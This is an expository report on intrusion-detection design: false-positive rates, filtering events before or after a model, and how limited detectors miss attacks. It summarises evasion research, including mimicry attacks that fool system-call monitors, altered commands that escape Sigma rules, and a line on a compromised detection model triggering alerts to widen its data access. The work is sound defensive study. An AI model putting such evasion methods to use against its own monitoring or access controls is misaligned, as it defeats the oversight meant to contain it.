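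The remaining reason was that detectors were difficult to evaluate. Companies rarely share records of their traffic, and in 2010 many researchers were still testing on simulated data from the late 1990s. Researchers now have newer data and understand better how tests go wrong, but evaluation is still difficult. Bilot and Pasquier found that earlier studies of provenance graphs had inflated their results by how they labelled attacks. Some counted every item within two steps of a malicious one as malicious, so a detector received credit for flagging harmless neighbours. Bilot and Pasquier checked the data by hand and found only 41 to 123 malicious items per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands.

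Under the stricter labels, most existing detectors did poorly, and only Orthrus and Velox found all the attacks with high precision. These two would be a major advance on the detectors Axelsson reviewed if they performed as well in ordinary companies. But Bilot and Pasquier themselves doubt that the test data are realistic. The harmless activity is partly synthetic, which makes it easier to recognise as normal, and the attacks are unusually conspicuous.

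### False alarms in working SOCs

Field studies give a better idea of the workload, but most of their alerts come from fixed rules, not learned detectors. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and only two used tools based on machine learning. The researchers recruited people through senior contacts, so the sample wasn't random, and they used the survey mainly to choose interview topics.

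The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for one SOC. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of those alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate explanation. One SOC's customer apparently sold folding tables, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. In another SOC, analysts noticed a huge and unfamiliar burst of network traffic, then learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. A broad anomaly detector would have correctly flagged that traffic as unusual, but investigating it would still have wasted the analysts' time.

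In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The SOC received an average of about 135,000 alerts a day in the first part of the period and 25,000 in the second. In the second part, software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Reviewing those at one minute each would take about 230 hours a day.

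Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second part by cause:

- successful attacks: 0.01%
- failed attempts that the software blocked: 27%
- benign triggers: 49%
- unknown: 24%

The precision of these alerts is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as malicious and at least 27% if failed attempts do too. The lower figure is based on only three known attacks in this part of the period, and one of them, on a database server, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts that the attacks triggered. If that attack had triggered only a few alerts, the precision would have been about a hundred times lower.

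Despite the large number of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks over the whole period raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other sources. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so the proportions may differ at a private company. Because the alerts came from rules, the study cannot measure the false positive rate of a learned detector. It shows how much legitimate activity looks like an attack, which is a problem for both kinds of detector.

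Too many false alarms can also make analysts distrust the true ones. When intruders broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed tool detected their malware, and a security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the tool. Target's security team had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malware, as SOCs often do when they have seen too many false alarms to trust it.

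In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts often identified real threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. This makes it harder for others to check those decisions and to learn from them which alarms a detector should stop raising. It also complicates training a model on analysts' verdicts, since a correct label may come with a wrong explanation.

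### The case for breadth

Broad anomaly detection produces many false alarms, but it needs no list of known attacks, an advantage that is hard to replace. A classifier can learn only from attacks that someone has already found and labelled. Axelsson noted that detection rates fell sharply when researchers tested detectors built on known attack patterns against attacks new to those detectors. A broad detector may also flag an employee who misuses legitimate access, because the overall behaviour can be unusual even if no rule forbids any single step.

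There is some evidence that a measure of what is unusual could help analysts decide which alerts to read first, even where it is too imprecise to raise alarms alone. Orthrus, which had no examples of attacks to learn from, flagged at least one malicious item in every attack across six datasets, though these datasets have the same weaknesses as the other test data. At the supercomputing centre, all three attacks in the later period involved rare combinations of alerts. The database server had 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine. Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate.

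Rimmer and colleagues report that commercial products very rarely rely on anomaly detection alone and usually pair it with detection of known attacks. Matching known patterns catches familiar attacks with fewer false alarms, and the anomaly detector gives the SOC some chance of noticing the rest.

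## Does limiting detection to security-relevant events work better?

Limiting detection to security-relevant events usually raises the share of alerts that are true, but it also misses some attacks. An event is security-relevant if domain knowledge links it to something an attacker would do, such as giving an ordinary account administrator rights. Whether the limit is worth the missed attacks depends largely on how many false alarms the remaining events cause, which researchers have rarely measured.

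### Three places to apply a limit

Designers can limit a model's input, its target, or its output. The detector that scored the Administrator's midnight login could have any of these limits.

A filter selects which events reach the model. For example, the company could send it only logins to administrator accounts.

Limiting the target restricts which attacks the model looks for. The company could build the detector to find only stolen administrator passwords, using measurements that such a theft would affect, such as whether the device is new. The model might still receive data from every login.

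The model scores every login, and rules then decide which anomalies become alerts. For example, a rule discards a high score if the IT department had scheduled maintenance for that night.

Only the filter before the model restricts what the model can read. Rules after the model restrict what it can trigger, because an anomaly that a rule discards can't reach an analyst or start a playbook. A narrow detection target does neither by itself, but it helps designers do both, because they can't work out which data a detector needs until they know what it is for.

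### Before the model: the system calls of privileged programs

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) described an early detector with this kind of filter. The detector monitored only the system calls of privileged programs, which run as "root", the account with full control of a Unix computer. It used the names of the calls but not their details, such as which file a program opened.

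The researchers had several reasons for this choice. A program can do damage only by running and making system calls, and a root program can do more damage because it has access to more of the machine. Many outside attacks also arrive through root programs that accept network connections. Finally, root programs do a limited range of things, and their behavior changes little from month to month.

That stability may have mattered as much as the danger. Most earlier anomaly detectors had profiled users. Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji recalled in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (2008) that critics often faulted those detectors for false alarms because people behave erratically. Forrest and her colleagues concluded that a detector should monitor something that stays stable in normal use and that attacks disturb. A filter that selects events only because attackers care about them meets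 the second condition but does not ensure stability in normal use.

The detector learns which calls normally follow which. Suppose a normal run of a program makes these eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit.) For each call, the detector records which calls came one, two and three places later. In a new run, the program makes the same calls except that the fourth is open instead of mmap. Four of the new run's pairs of calls are missing from the record. For example, open never came two places after read in the normal run.

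Pairing each call in a run of L calls with up to k calls that follow it gives k × (L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here L is 8 and k is 3, so there are 3 × (8 − 2) = 18 pairs. Four of them are mismatches, a rate of 22%.

Forrest and colleagues trained the detector on sendmail, a program that delivers email, by sending 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal uses as they could think of. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. The researchers also compared other programs, such as ftp and ping, with sendmail's record using windows of six calls, and between 5% and 32% of the patterns didn't match. A single profile for the whole machine would have had to accept all those patterns as normal, so it could have missed an attack on sendmail that produced them.

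With the same window, the attacks produced these mismatch rates:

- adding text to a protected file through a sendmail option: 4.1%
- overflowing sendmail's memory with a long error message: 1.5% to 4.2%
- overwriting a file through the printing program lpr: 1.4%
- writing to a file through an old mail alias called "decode": 0.3%

A harmless mail-forwarding loop between two accounts had a rate of 1.8%, so any threshold on this rate low enough to catch the decode attack would also flag the loop. The researchers later found that many of the anomalies they detected were similar faults, including failed print jobs and wrong settings. They considered detecting these faults a benefit, and a system administrator might agree, but a SOC would have to count them as false positives.

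The 1996 experiments showed that the behaviour of a privileged program can be regular enough for attacks to stand out. They don't show how much the filter helped, because the researchers never ran the detector on all programs for comparison. The researchers also set no threshold, so they had no false positive rate to report. Axelsson's review offers some further support for limiting detection, since the two methods that came close to his requirement also worked on the system calls of privileged programs. But a detector limited to those programs could miss someone who logs in with a stolen password, because that person may never make them behave unusually.

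### In the target: malformed web requests

Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the scope narrow was about which attacks a detector should find. They wanted researchers to choose those attacks, and work out why the attacks would look unusual in the data, before choosing a learning algorithm.

Their example was a detector by Kruegel and colleagues for attacks on web applications. A request to a web application carries values that the visitor supplies, such as a search term or a postcode. The detector learned what these values normally looked like for each application, including their length and characters, and flagged requests that did not fit.

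This works because an attacker often can't avoid departing from normal input. Suppose a postcode field normally receives five to eight characters. An attacker who wants to overflow the program's memory may have to send several hundred, and one who wants to insert a database command will probably need quotation marks or semicolons. Customers rarely enter either. A sudden rush of customers might trigger a detector of unusual traffic, but it wouldn't change the length of the postcodes they enter.

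The target must therefore be something that attackers do and that colleagues and customers rarely do. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann, 2017) describes detectors for the internal systems behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One of them had a target that met only the first condition. Security experts had told the Microsoft team that attackers disguise their tools with names close to those of common programs, such as "ccalc.exe" for the Windows calculator, calc.exe. The team built a detector for suspicious program names and related details.

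Most of its alerts were false, although they matched the experts' description of what attackers do. One alert concerned psping.exe, which looks like a disguised version of the network tool ping.exe. Investigators found that it was a popular system utility that Microsoft's engineers were using. They repeatedly found harmless explanations for alerts that had looked worth investigating.

After this experience, Siva Kumar and colleagues aimed for "security interesting" alerts, which capture attackers' tools and methods while ignoring expected activity. They advised engineers to first ask security experts whether attackers' methods overlap with expected activity. They called the overlap a "hygiene" problem when it came from staff breaking the rules. For example, intruders often give themselves administrator rights on a machine. Microsoft's engineers were supposed to request such rights through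 a system that granted them temporarily and monitored their use. They often skipped the request when fixing a fault, which made their activity look almost exactly like an intruder's.

To fix this, the team enforced the procedure before trying to improve the model. Unlike any filter, enforcement removes false alarms without removing events. But it is only possible where staff have a reasonable alternative. Microsoft could tell engineers to request their rights properly, but it would have had less reason to forbid a useful network tool because of its name.

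### After the model: unusual logins at Microsoft

The best-known figures for filtering alerts come from another Azure detector, which looked for logins from unusual places. If a user who always logs in from New York appears in Sydney, the system should require a second proof of identity. The first version had a false positive rate of 28%, which meant it flagged 280 million logins as suspicious.

Siva Kumar and colleagues kept the model and added rules to filter its output. The rules recognised company proxies (which can make an employee in one city appear to be in another), mobile phone networks, and likely holidays or business trips. The false positive rate fell below 0.001%.

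The two original figures imply a total of one billion logins, slightly less than one day's worth for Azure's internal systems, which recorded 450 billion a year. If the new rate applied to the same billion logins, at most 10,000 false alarms remained, so the rules had removed more than 99.99% of the original false alarms.

Whether 10,000 is a small number depends on the response. A second proof of identity would take each of 10,000 people a few seconds to provide. If analysts had to investigate each login for ten minutes, the work would take almost 1,700 hours.

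The reduction is impressive, but the team didn't report the detection rate before or after adding the rules, how many of the logins were malicious, or how many true alerts the rules discarded. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the precision. Even a rule that discarded every alert would bring the false positive rate to zero. The rules may also discard a true alert when an intruder connects over a mobile network or while the account's owner is on holiday.

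The first version was also a poor detector. Its errors came largely from lacking ordinary facts about proxies and travel, so a model that received those facts as inputs might have avoided many of these errors. Siva Kumar and colleagues used rules as inputs to their network detector, each encoded as 1 or 0. They recommended this for rules that change slowly, such as firewall rules, but not for temporary facts, such as one employee's holiday dates. They had also tried combining rules and probabilities in a single model, but that model took too long to run on a large cloud service.

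Filters need maintenance too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of hand-written detection rules in the Sigma format. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

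One of the rules checks for programs that open the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added a line exempting a Windows program called taskhostw.exe because it had been causing false alarms. Adding an exemption like this is quick while the false alarms are recent. To remove it later, someone has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies, and usually nobody is assigned to do that.

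The Sigma rules are not learned models, so the ratio may not apply exactly here. But a filter on a model's output is the same kind of rule, and some of Microsoft's filters would clearly become outdated, such as an exemption for an employee's trip to Sydney, which is correct only until the employee returns.

### The million-event case with a filter

Filtering events can improve detection, but not always. At the company with 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious, the detector without a filter raised 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 1.8%.

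Suppose the company now passes on only the 20,000 events it considers security-relevant, such as administrator logins and changes to permissions, and these include 16 of the 20 malicious events. If the detector keeps its detection rate of 90% and its false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 true alerts and 0.001 × 19,984 = about 20 false ones. Precision rises to 14.4 in 34.4, or 42%. At ten minutes per alert, the daily review takes less than six hours instead of about 170.

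The company's overall detection rate falls from 90% to 72% (14.4 in 20) because four of the 20 malicious events never reach the detector.

The filter acts as a crude detector. It keeps 80% of malicious events and 2% of harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds that an event is malicious by 80/2 = 40. Those odds are about 1 to 50,000 before filtering and about 1 to 1,250 after. The model multiplies them by another 900, as before, so the odds for a flagged event are about 1 to 1.4.

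Multiplying the two figures in this way assumes that the model is wrong as rarely on the remaining events as it was on all of them. That is often too optimistic. The filter removes a great deal of routine activity that the model found easy to recognise as normal. It keeps administrators' work, which is irregular and can look like an attack. The false positive rate within the subset may therefore be much higher than 0.1%:

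| False positive rate within the subset | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.4 | 20 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 14.4 | 100 | 13% |
| 1% | 14.4 | 200 | 6.7% |
| 4% | 14.4 | 799 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 14.4 | 999 | 1.4% |

Without the filter, there were 1,000 false alerts for 18 true ones, or about 55.6 false alerts for each true one. With the filter, there are 14.4 true alerts, so the ratio is the same at 14.4 × 55.6, or about 800, false alerts, which is 4% of the 19,984 harmless events in the subset. The filter improves precision only if the false positive rate on the subset is below 4%. At a higher rate, the company has lower precision than before and also misses more attacks.

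A company can check whether the filter would lower precision before building it, by counting how many of last month's false alarms came from events that the filter would keep. In the example, precision falls if more than 800 of the original 1,000 false alarms came from the 2% of events that the filter keeps. That could well be true at a company with Microsoft's hygiene problem, where engineers keep giving themselves administrator rights.

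False positive rates of several per cent occur outside laboratories. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five provenance-graph detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. Where harmless activity kept changing, three of the five had false positive rates above 23% even with no attack under way. The researchers' own method cut one rate from about 25% to about 10%. These detectors judge programs and files rather than single events, so their rates don't fit directly into the table, but they suggest that a company should measure its false positive rate rather than assume it is 0.1%.

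This is partly because real computers are so varied. In the standard test data, Xiao and colleagues found that for more than 96% of programs, less than a fifth of the recorded activity was new to the detector. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and for about 20% of programs, all of the activity was new.

If the company let the model score all 1,000,000 events and then discarded alerts from the same 980,000, it would still be left with 14 true and 20 false alerts, as long as the scores didn't change. Filtering before the model runs keeps those 980,000 events, and whatever they reveal about employees, out of the model's reach. If the company filters afterward instead, the model can use the events as context, and the company can go back to the discarded anomalies if it needs them for an investigation.

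Raising the detector's threshold is a simpler alternative to filtering. The company could keep all its events and raise the threshold until only 20 false alarms a day remain. If the detector still caught more than 72% of malicious events, it would have higher precision and a higher detection rate than it does with the filter. Comparing precision before and after filtering, as the example does, therefore overstates the filter's benefit. A fair test would compare detection rates at the same number of false alarms.

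### Has anyone compared the two directly?

No published study seems to have run the same learned attack detector on full telemetry and on a security-relevant subset of it, and reported both missed attacks and false alarms. The closest experiments each differ from that test in an important way.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Events to Augment Log-based Anomaly Detection Models*, did compare models trained with and without certain types of log message, but the models were meant to detect system faults, not attacks. The comparison covered six models and logs from three large computer systems. They measured success by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate, which is 1 only if both are perfect.

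Removing messages improved the F1 score in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and system and left it unchanged in the other two. Some messages had been causing the models to make errors. In one system, a routine message about serving a block of data was about as common in normal records as in faulty ones. Removing it raised one model's detection rate by almost 23 percentage points.

The average does not show a tradeoff that a SOC might reject. On logs from the BGL supercomputer, a simple model's precision rose from 19% to 98%, but its detection rate fell from 83% to 46%. Its F1 score doubled even though it now missed more than half of the faults.

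The researchers chose which messages to remove by testing whether the F1 score held up without them, so a good F1 score afterwards is not very surprising. Their automatic tool, LogCleaner, is better evidence because it chooses messages without running the models. On all three systems, it also improved the F1 score of both neural networks they tested. But LogCleaner relies on labelled examples of past faults, and security teams have few labelled attacks. Unlike faults, attackers also adapt. On one system, a single type of message out of 1,406 was enough to identify nearly all the anomalies, and an attacker who learned of such a message would try not to cause it.

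Researchers who work with provenance graphs already filter their logs before looking for attacks. *OMNISEC* (2025) describes methods that use alert rules to keep suspicious events and discard those unrelated to attacks. The main purpose of filtering is to make the analysis faster and use fewer resources, so its effect on a learned detector's errors remains an open question.

Choosing events for their security relevance can even mean collecting more of them. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) lists 85 things to monitor, drawn from reports of real attacks. Auditd, the standard Linux audit tool, covered only about half of them. For example, it missed changes to environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start. Intruders can use these variables to gain extra privileges, but changing one from the command line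 usually makes no system call, so a tool that records system calls misses the change.

The researchers reproduced two attacks and found that the additional monitoring raised their detector's F1 score by more than 12%. Both tests were tiny, and the larger had only about 3,400 programs, files and connections, while the standard datasets have hundreds of thousands or more. The researchers also did not remove any ordinary events, so the result supports adding relevant data but does not show the effect of filtering.

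The most recent evidence favours simple detectors. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) retested several learned detectors under strict conditions, setting each threshold from normal activity before looking at the test period. It compared them with an allowlist that flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data. The allowlist had the best F1 score on all four main datasets.

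The allowlist did better than the other detectors, but they performed poorly. On three of the datasets, the allowlist's own F1 score was about 0.1 or lower. On two of those, Orthrus and Velox flagged practically no malicious programs at the chosen thresholds, though both had found every attack in Bilot and Pasquier's tests. The allowlist reads only two fields per program, but it flags every unfamiliar program, whether or not the event is security-relevant. Its results therefore show that a detector can sometimes do without most of its data, but they can't show that judging fewer events helps.

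On the fourth dataset, Theia, the extra data did seem useful. Theia's records had 87% of the relevant fields filled in, compared with 24% to 53% in the other datasets. A learned detector called Theseus, which reads the details of programs, files and connections, nearly matched the allowlist, with an F1 score of 0.25 against 0.27. When Guerra and colleagues lowered its threshold to 60% of the original value, its score rose to 0.62, and it still raised fewer false alarms than the allowlist. But they found that setting by trying thresholds on the test data, so a company choosing a threshold in advance would not have known to use it.

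## What does a limited detector miss, and can it be recovered?

A limited detector misses attacks that fall outside the events it checks. A company can find some of them later, but usually only if it has kept the records that the detector didn't check.

A limited detector can miss an attack for four main reasons. The attack may produce no event on the detector's list, or its events may each look harmless alone. The intruder may use the same tools as the company's administrators, or may know which events are on the list and avoid causing them.

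### Attacks that leave no listed event

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has already logged in. A detector that checked only password logins would probably have received no data about the intrusion.

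The intrusion left traces in MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, but Microsoft's customers could read that log only if they paid for a premium service. The British victims lacked the enhanced logs, which made it harder for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft told it about the hackers' earlier activity.

A list of rules can also miss an attack it was meant to cover. Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, tested Snort, a popular network detector that uses hand-written rules, on traffic that contained known attacks. Snort had several rules for a well-known flaw in Windows file sharing, but none raised an alert. Suricata, a similar product, caught the attack with its default rules. In an attack on a database, Snort raised alerts for only 4 of 62 malicious records, and those alerts concerned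 network packet size. One of its database rules searched for a piece of text that attackers often use, so an attack without that text didn't trigger it.

Snort isn't a learned component, but a classifier could fail in the same way if all its training examples came from one version of an attack.

### Harmless steps and familiar tools

Suppose someone enters a wrong password five times and then logs in. Employees do this every day, and so do intruders who guess correctly on the sixth attempt. To tell them apart, a detector needs the whole sequence and some context, such as whether the login came from a familiar address. A filter that keeps only failed logins removes the successful login, which is the most important event. A rule that counts failures within five minutes misses an intruder who tries once an hour.

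Other intruders avoid suspicious programs. The NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) describes "living off the land" as using tools already on the system instead of bringing in malicious code. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password might open a remote session with the same program the IT department routinely uses.

Agencies from five countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote a guide to the problem called *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*. Several of the agencies had used these techniques in red-team exercises to gain lasting access without detection, according to *Joint Guidance*, a page by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ).

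Adding administrative tools to the list would make the detector classify much of the IT department's ordinary work, and such work caused many of the false alarms at Azure. Knowing whether the administrator normally uses the tool and what happened on the machine just before would help, but those events are often routine, so a filter removes them.

### Mimicry attacks

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design an attack to evade it. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied what they called mimicry attacks, in which an attacker takes over a program and does harm while making the program's behaviour resemble what the detector accepts as normal.

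Wagner and Soto tested pH, a successor to the system-call detector that Forrest and colleagues described in 1996. Like that detector, pH keeps a record of a program's normal calls, and it slows the program down when unfamiliar sequences accumulate. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how pH works and can guess most of the record, because the same software behaves similarly on similar machines. They also assumed that the attacker can take control of the program without causing an unusual call, as many common break-ins allow.

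Wagner and Soto began with an existing attack on a file-transfer server, which pH detected. They then wrote a program to search for a sequence of calls that would carry out the attack's harmful steps without causing a mismatch in pH. The first search failed because the attack needed three calls that always caused mismatches. They changed the attack to avoid those calls, and the search then found a sequence with no mismatches, so lowering pH's threshold would not have helped. Once they had the search program, the work took only a few hours.

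The detector read only the names of calls, which made this easier because opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto advised designers to monitor the details of calls as well, and to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Monitoring the details gives the detector more data, which conflicts with a strict reading of least privilege, but a detector that can't distinguish the password file from any other file arguably has less data than its task requires.

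Wagner and Soto tested only one attack on one program and one detector, and they did not run the modified attack against a protected machine. Their study shows that mimicry is possible, but not how often real attackers would succeed. Broad detectors are vulnerable too, since an attacker can imitate any behaviour that a detector has learned to accept, but the attacker has less to imitate to evade a narrow one.

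The attacker's task is even easier when the list is public, because an attack can be tested against it beforehand. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 public Sigma rules that check for suspicious program starts on Windows. For 129 of them (44%), they found a way to change the command slightly so that it had the same effect but escaped all or part of the rule.

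### Attacks that cross between detectors

A company can have a good detector for each of its systems and still miss an attack that moves between them. Siva Kumar and colleagues described this problem at Azure, which depended on more than 300 internal services. Privacy concerns and other restrictions often kept a detector for one service from using another service's data. An intruder might compromise the service that handles authentication and then the one that controls storage. The first detector might rate the login as slightly unusual and the second might rate the downloads the same way, but neither would have enough evidence for an alert.

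The Azure team had some success combining the detectors' outputs, for example by using their scores as inputs to a simple model. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious. The authentication detector gives a session a score that is 30 times as common in malicious sessions as in harmless ones, so the probability of an attack is about 0.3%. The storage detector gives the same session a score that is 40 times as common, which on its own would mean a probability of about 0.4%. If the two scores are independent, the pair is 30 × 40 = 1,200 times as common in malicious sessions, and the probability rises to about 11%, which is probably high enough for an analyst to want to see the session.

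The combining model needs only the scores and a label linking them to the same session, so it doesn't have to read either service's records. But each detector has to pass on scores too low to trigger its own alert, and the linking label has to exist. In the 2023 email intrusion, the logs Microsoft gave customers didn't show how the hackers' tokens were related, which made tracking difficult.

Combining scores works less well when two detectors monitor the same activity at different levels of detail. One might record that a user opened a document, while the other records what the document then did in memory. Their scores partly measure the same thing, so multiplying them would count some of the evidence twice. Siva Kumar and colleagues had no general solution to this and gave no detection rates for the cases where combining did help.

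They also proposed a version for regions with different privacy laws, in which each region's model sends only cleaned results to a central model. This version needs more maintenance, because changing the code in one region will probably mean retraining the central model.

### Few false alarms, many missed attacks

In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) measured how many suspicious logins two common kinds of detector missed. They built a small test network, attacked one of its computers from another, and condensed hundreds of login records into 75 scenarios, of which they labelled 24 normal and 51 anomalous. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address.

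Wazuh, a security monitoring platform, applied fixed rules to the activity. OpenSearch, a data analysis platform, used a statistical detector to look for departures from earlier behaviour. Henshaw and Karmakar also gave written descriptions of the scenarios to three language models, and the table shows the two that answered reliably:

| Detector | Anomalous scenarios found (of 51) | Borderline cases found (of 20) | False alarms (of 24) |
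|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |

Wazuh missed 68.6% of the anomalous scenarios (its false negative rate), and OpenSearch missed 74.5%. Both would look excellent if judged only by their false positive rates, which were 4.2% for Wazuh and zero for OpenSearch.

Llama found 29 more anomalous scenarios than Wazuh and raised only one more false alarm. The third language model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave a usable answer for only 22 of the 75 scenarios in the main run, although 21 of those were correct. Its other 53 answers did not follow the required format, so other software could not have processed them.

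The false alarm figures are much less certain than they appear in the table because they come from only 24 normal scenarios. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in those scenarios could have an actual false positive rate of about 12%. If Llama's rate of 2 in 24 held at a company with 10,000 login sessions a day, Llama would raise more than 800 false alarms daily.

The language models also had an easier task than a detector in a working SOC. The researchers had already grouped related events and described the pattern in words. They also gave the models seven warning signs, such as logins from places too far apart for one person to travel between in the time between them. They did not test the models without these hints, and they acknowledged that the experiment doesn't prove the models' grasp of context caused the improvement. But all three were small models from 2024 and 2025, and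 a current model might do better.

The study compares detection methods on the same login activity. The researchers did not run any detector on a narrow set of events and then on a wider one, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of detection scope.

To recover attacks that the first detector missed, a second model has to read events that the first one did not flag. Henshaw and Karmakar ran the language models separately from Wazuh. A company that raised an alert whenever either Wazuh or Llama flagged a scenario would find at least 45 of the 51 anomalous scenarios, with at most three false alarms. Henshaw and Karmakar mention LogRAG, an earlier system in which a language model rechecks only the logs that another detector has flagged. With Wazuh as the first detector, that design could find no more than 16 of the 51.

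### Collect broadly, alert narrowly

A company can store many kinds of event but raise alerts on only a few. The US State Department caught the 2023 email intrusion this way. It had paid for the premium service that included the MailItemsAccessed log, and its security staff had written their own alert rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", for that log.

The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023, a day after the department's SOC noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft then widened the investigation and found 21 more organisations that the hackers had reached.

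The rule was not a learned model, but the arrangement would work the same way with one. The rule was only a partial success. It detected an intrusion that Microsoft had missed, but by then the hackers had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

This remedy adds storage costs and creates a privacy risk, because a record of who opened which email is sensitive and useful to an intruder. The Cyber Safety Review Board nevertheless recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data and keep those logs for at least six months at no extra charge. It also recommended keeping a signing key's logs for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

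A system can store records without letting the detector read them. The enforcement layer can block the detector's access to the archive until an investigation requires it.

### Open more data after a confirmed alert

Under staged access, a model normally reads little data but gets temporary access to more after an analyst confirms an alert. For example, a login detector might read only the account, hour, machine and outcome of each login. Once an analyst confirmed an alert, the enforcement layer would let the model read everything about that account for three days.

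If the company has 10,000 accounts and five confirmed alerts a month, the model gets full access for 15 account-days out of 300,000, or 0.005%. If each alert opened the records automatically, without an analyst's confirmation, and the detector raised 50 alerts a day on different accounts, the total would be 4,500 account-days, 300 times as much.

Azure's engineers were supposed to request temporary administrator rights in a similar way, but often skipped the request when debugging. A model can't skip the request if the enforcement layer controls its only route to the data.

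The main drawback of staged access is delay, since the intruder can continue while the model waits for an analyst. It also doesn't help against an attack that never raises a first alert. An attacker who has already influenced the model could trigger an alert on purpose to widen the model's access, so each grant should cover only the accounts and machines involved.

### Review a sample of the excluded events

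Analysts could also check a random sample of the events that the filter removes, but they would rarely find an attack. In the example of the million-event company, the filter removed 980,000 events a day, of which four were malicious. An analyst who reviewed 100 of them at random each day would find a malicious one about once every 2,450 days, or almost seven years.

Random samples are better for finding faults in the filter. If a software update caused the filter to discard administrator logins, and these made up 1% of the excluded events, a random sample of 100 excluded events would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

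The company could look for attacks among the excluded events by running a separate broad detector on them and having analysts review some of the events it flags. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, this detector would flag about 984 excluded events a day, including 3.6 malicious ones. Analysts who reviewed 50 of the flagged events a day would find a malicious one every five or six days. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day, so the company would need about one more analyst.

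The separate detector also needs read access to every event the filter was meant to keep from the model. The company can reduce the risk by making the detector's only permitted action adding events to the analysts' review queue.

### Revise the list after incidents

After each missed attack, the company can expand the detector's data to include the events that would have revealed the attack. This comes too late for the first victim, and each addition can bring new false alarms. It also requires records of what happened. Microsoft did not have the logs to determine how or when the hackers stole its signing key, so the Board advised cloud providers to review what they record about such systems.

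Companies can also learn from other people's incidents. In tests by Ficke and colleagues, Snort's default rules missed an attack that used a malicious PDF file, but another publisher's rules already covered it. New rules need testing, though. Uetz and colleagues found that 12 of the 292 Sigma rules they examined were faulty and failed to detect what their writers intended.

They also built AMIDES, a learned detector, to catch variations on attacks that a list already covers. It learns from the search terms in the company's existing rules and from harmless events on the company's network. It raises an alert when a new event is more like the rules than the harmless events, and it suggests which rules the attacker may have been avoiding. The original rules keep running alongside it.

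The researchers tested AMIDES on 512 attack variations they had written by hand and on four weeks of events from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. It caught 70% of the variations with no false alarms, even though the test had about 145,000 harmless events for every malicious one. This is strong evidence that a company can recover some missed attacks without flagging everything unusual.

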